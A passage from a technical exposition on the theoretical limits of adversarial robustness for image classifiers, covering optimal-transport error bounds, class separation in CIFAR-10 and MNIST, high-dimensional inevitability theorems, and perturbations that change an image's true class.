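Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the cost is 0 for a move of at most $2\epsilon$ and 1 for a longer move, so the minimum total cost is $1 - M$.

The pairs show that no classifier can do better than $M/2$. To find a classifier that does this well, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which implies that there is a set of images $A$ with

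$$p_H(A) - p_F(A^{2\epsilon}) = 1 - M,$$

where $A^{2\epsilon}$ contains every image within $2\epsilon$ of $A$. (In some cases there are only sets that come arbitrarily close to this value.) Let the classifier answer "horse" within $\epsilon$ of $A$ and "frog" everywhere else. A horse in $A$ then keeps its label under every allowed change. So does a frog outside $A^{2\epsilon}$, because the attacker can't bring it within $\epsilon$ of $A$. The accuracy under attack is therefore at least

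$$\tfrac12\big[p_H(A) + 1 - p_F(A^{2\epsilon})\big] = 1 - \frac{M}{2}.$$

### Two bell curves

Suppose each image is a single number. Horses follow a Gaussian centred on −1 and frogs one centred on +1, both with $\sigma = 0.5$. The best way to pair horses with frogs is to slide the horse curve right by $2\epsilon$ and measure the area it shares with the frog curve. The centres are then $2 - 2\epsilon$ apart, and the shared area is $M = 2\,\Phi(-(1-\epsilon)/\sigma)$.

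| Attack budget $\epsilon$ | Share we can pair, $M$ | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| 0.75 | 61.7% | 30.9% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 50% |

A decision boundary at 0 reaches these limits for budgets up to 1. With a larger budget, this boundary would be wrong more than half the time, and always answering "horse" would be better.

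In many dimensions, classes that are easy to tell apart can still be impossible to protect from attack. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) uses artificial images of 19 by 19 cells in which only the centre cell depends on the class. Suppose this cell averages +4 in one class and −4 in the other, and every cell has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier then misclassifies 0.003% of unaltered images. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 5.7 can raise that to 50%, even though the budget is less than a third of the typical $L_2$ norm of the noise.

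Class overlap can also force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget can remove the class difference from every number whose class averages are closer to zero than the budget. For example, one number might average +2 for frogs and −2 for horses, while 100 others average +0.3 and −0.3, again with noise of 1.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under an $L_\infty$ attack of 0.3 |
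|---|---|---|
| Weights each number by its class average | 0.02% | 17% |
| Uses only the strongest number | 2.3% | 4.5% |

No classifier can get its error below 4.5% under this attack. The 100 weak numbers are like the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. They are real evidence of the class, but a robust classifier has to ignore them.

### How far apart real classes are

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the best pairing between 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images of cats and 2,000 of horses. The lowest possible error stayed at zero up to an $L_\infty$ budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Pydi and Jog compared cats with dogs and found the lowest possible error was still zero at 40/255.

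Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between any two images of different classes:

| Dataset | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training image | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
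| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images from different classes differs by 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. An attacker who moves both images 8 steps toward each other closes only 16 of those steps, and would need to move each image by 27 to make them identical.

A few images are exceptions. Yang and colleagues left out three SVHN images and a handful from Restricted ImageNet, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. *OCCAM* (2024) later found no such duplicates in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images, and 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images. These exceptions are far too few to explain why attacks succeed so often.

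If all the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can withstand any change smaller than $r$ by choosing the class nearest to its input. An image of a horse starts at distance 0 from the horses and at least $2r$ from every other class, so after such a change it is still closest to the horses. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. They found that robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed the gap.

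### Why separation is weak evidence

The measurements show that a classifier could be robust on the images in these datasets. They are much weaker evidence about new images, because even meaningless data can be well separated. Suppose 50,000 CIFAR-sized images of random static are each labelled by a coin toss. Two such images nearly always differ by almost the full brightness range in at least one of their 3,072 values, and even the closest pair would differ by about 0.9 of that range. By this measure the two classes are much better separated than those of CIFAR-10, but no classifier could label new static correctly more than half the time.

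Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee robustness on the full distribution of images, and Pydi and Jog say the same about theirs. When Pydi and Jog replaced each CIFAR-10 image with a wide Gaussian centred on it, the lowest possible error at an $L_2$ budget of 3 rose from zero to at least 25%. That figure depends on the width they chose, so it doesn't measure the real overlap either.

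Classes can also be far apart without forming compact groups. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would misclassify such an image even without an attack. Class separation is also not enough to determine how much noise to use in training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training noise less than a fifth as large as the separation suggested.

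The performance of existing classifiers is better evidence. Adversarial training can raise CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to roughly 75%. Unless a stronger attack would lower that figure, class overlap can explain errors on at most a quarter of the images, and the rest of an ordinary network's vulnerability must come from the network and its training. Overlap may explain even fewer errors, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy on such images levels off near 90%, although the attacks used were aimed at networks.

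### Does high dimension make attacks unavoidable?

Some theorems seem to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3 (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*). The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

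They proved that if a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10. Doubling the distance requires fewer than two errors per million points.

However, the lowest possible error on this data is zero for any $L_2$ budget below 0.15, because the spheres are 0.3 apart and a classifier can separate them by distance from the centre. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that could represent this solution. Training produced a perfect version with unlimited data, but not with only a million examples.

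Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for every classifier on the pixel cube. Choose a class whose label covers at most half of the cube. The other labels then cover at least half, and in many dimensions nearly every point of the cube lies close to any region that large. If the density of the class never exceeds $U$, a random image from it is either misclassified or within an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of an error, with probability at least

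$$1 - U\, \frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

The result depends heavily on $U$. At $\epsilon = 1.74$, the $L_2$ length of a change of 8/255 in every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee disappears once $U$ reaches about 2 billion. A class spread evenly over a cube with sides 0.7% shorter than the full brightness range has that density. Photographs must be far more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when a class fills the whole cube of possible images.

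Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone doesn't make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of an MNIST image becomes a 2-by-2 block, the image has four times as many pixels, but an attacker needs exactly twice the $L_2$ distance to fool the best possible classifier. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged MNIST digits with about the same number of pixels. They attribute this partly to CIFAR-10 classes being more spread out, but CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

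In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are highly concentrated. An image of a horse is safe only if it lies at least $\epsilon$ inside the region that the classifier labels "horse". In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing the outer 1% of the radius from a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. For the classifier to be robust, nearly all the horse images must lie in a core of this kind.

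Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if each class is concentrated in its own region and rarely falls within $2\epsilon$ of the other classes' regions. In one of their examples, a class is so concentrated around a point on a sphere that its density has no upper limit. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues then no longer guarantees adversarial examples, and a flat decision boundary is robust.

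This counters the claim that attacks are unavoidable for all data, but it doesn't show how robust an image classifier can be. Because people classify natural images robustly, Pal and colleagues infer that these images are concentrated. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes attempts to estimate the limits of robustness from a dataset's measured concentration. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still treats as an open question whether real data have enough structure that the high-dimensional theorems don't apply.

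Similar geometry can also make the classifier the source of adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various image networks with random weights have adversarial examples, so a network can be vulnerable before it has seen any data.

### Changes that alter the true class

All these error rates count an altered image as an error if the classifier no longer gives it the original label. Pydi and Jog contrast this with a rule that uses the altered image's true class. Under the usual rule, even a classifier that is right about every possible image can have a high error rate, because some allowed changes alter an image's true class.

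In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered MNIST digits to look more like other digits. For each one, they searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to resemble it more closely. One version of the method changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average, and people agreed that the digit had changed in 55% of cases. The other could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and people agreed that the digit had changed in 21% of cases.

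Networks trained to resist ordinary attacks often kept the old label. On the successful examples, they agreed with people less than 58% of the time for the few-pixel changes and less than 5% for the $L_\infty$ changes. They were also more vulnerable to this error than undefended networks.

These results also show that the separation measurements don't rule out overlap between classes. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so perturbing each by at most 0.3 can't make any two of them identical. But a perturbation of that size can still turn one digit into another, because a convincing 3 doesn't have to be close to any 3 in the dataset.

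Pushing $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ apart would make this problem worse. Suppose a horse photograph is 0.2 from the point where the image really becomes a frog, and the noise in that direction has $\sigma = 0.1$. About 2.3% of noisy copies are frogs. A classifier that labels every copy correctly has a PR of 97.7%, while one that labels every copy a horse has a PR of 100%. The mistaken classifier also does better on the KL objective, because its average loss on "horse" is lower. Real frogs near that point in the training set would counteract this, but there may be none.

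Adversarial sampling concentrates on these images. If the accurate classifier's loss for the label "horse" is 10 on the copies that have become frogs and almost zero on the rest, then at PAT's $c_2$ of 0.42, frogs make up 61% of exact samples from $p_{\text{adv}}$, and training would label all of these frogs "horse".

A better $p_{\text{dis}}$ would be close to zero wherever the true class changes. Shi and Ding do something similar by limiting movement in the direction that separates the classes. When an attacker with a total budget of 5.7 can change the centre cell of their 19-by-19 images by at most 1.2, the best classifier's error under attack falls from 50% to about 0.3%. This works because the designer knows that the centre cell determines the class. For photographs, nobody can write down the equivalent direction, and a $p_{\text{dis}}$ learned from data can only approximate it.
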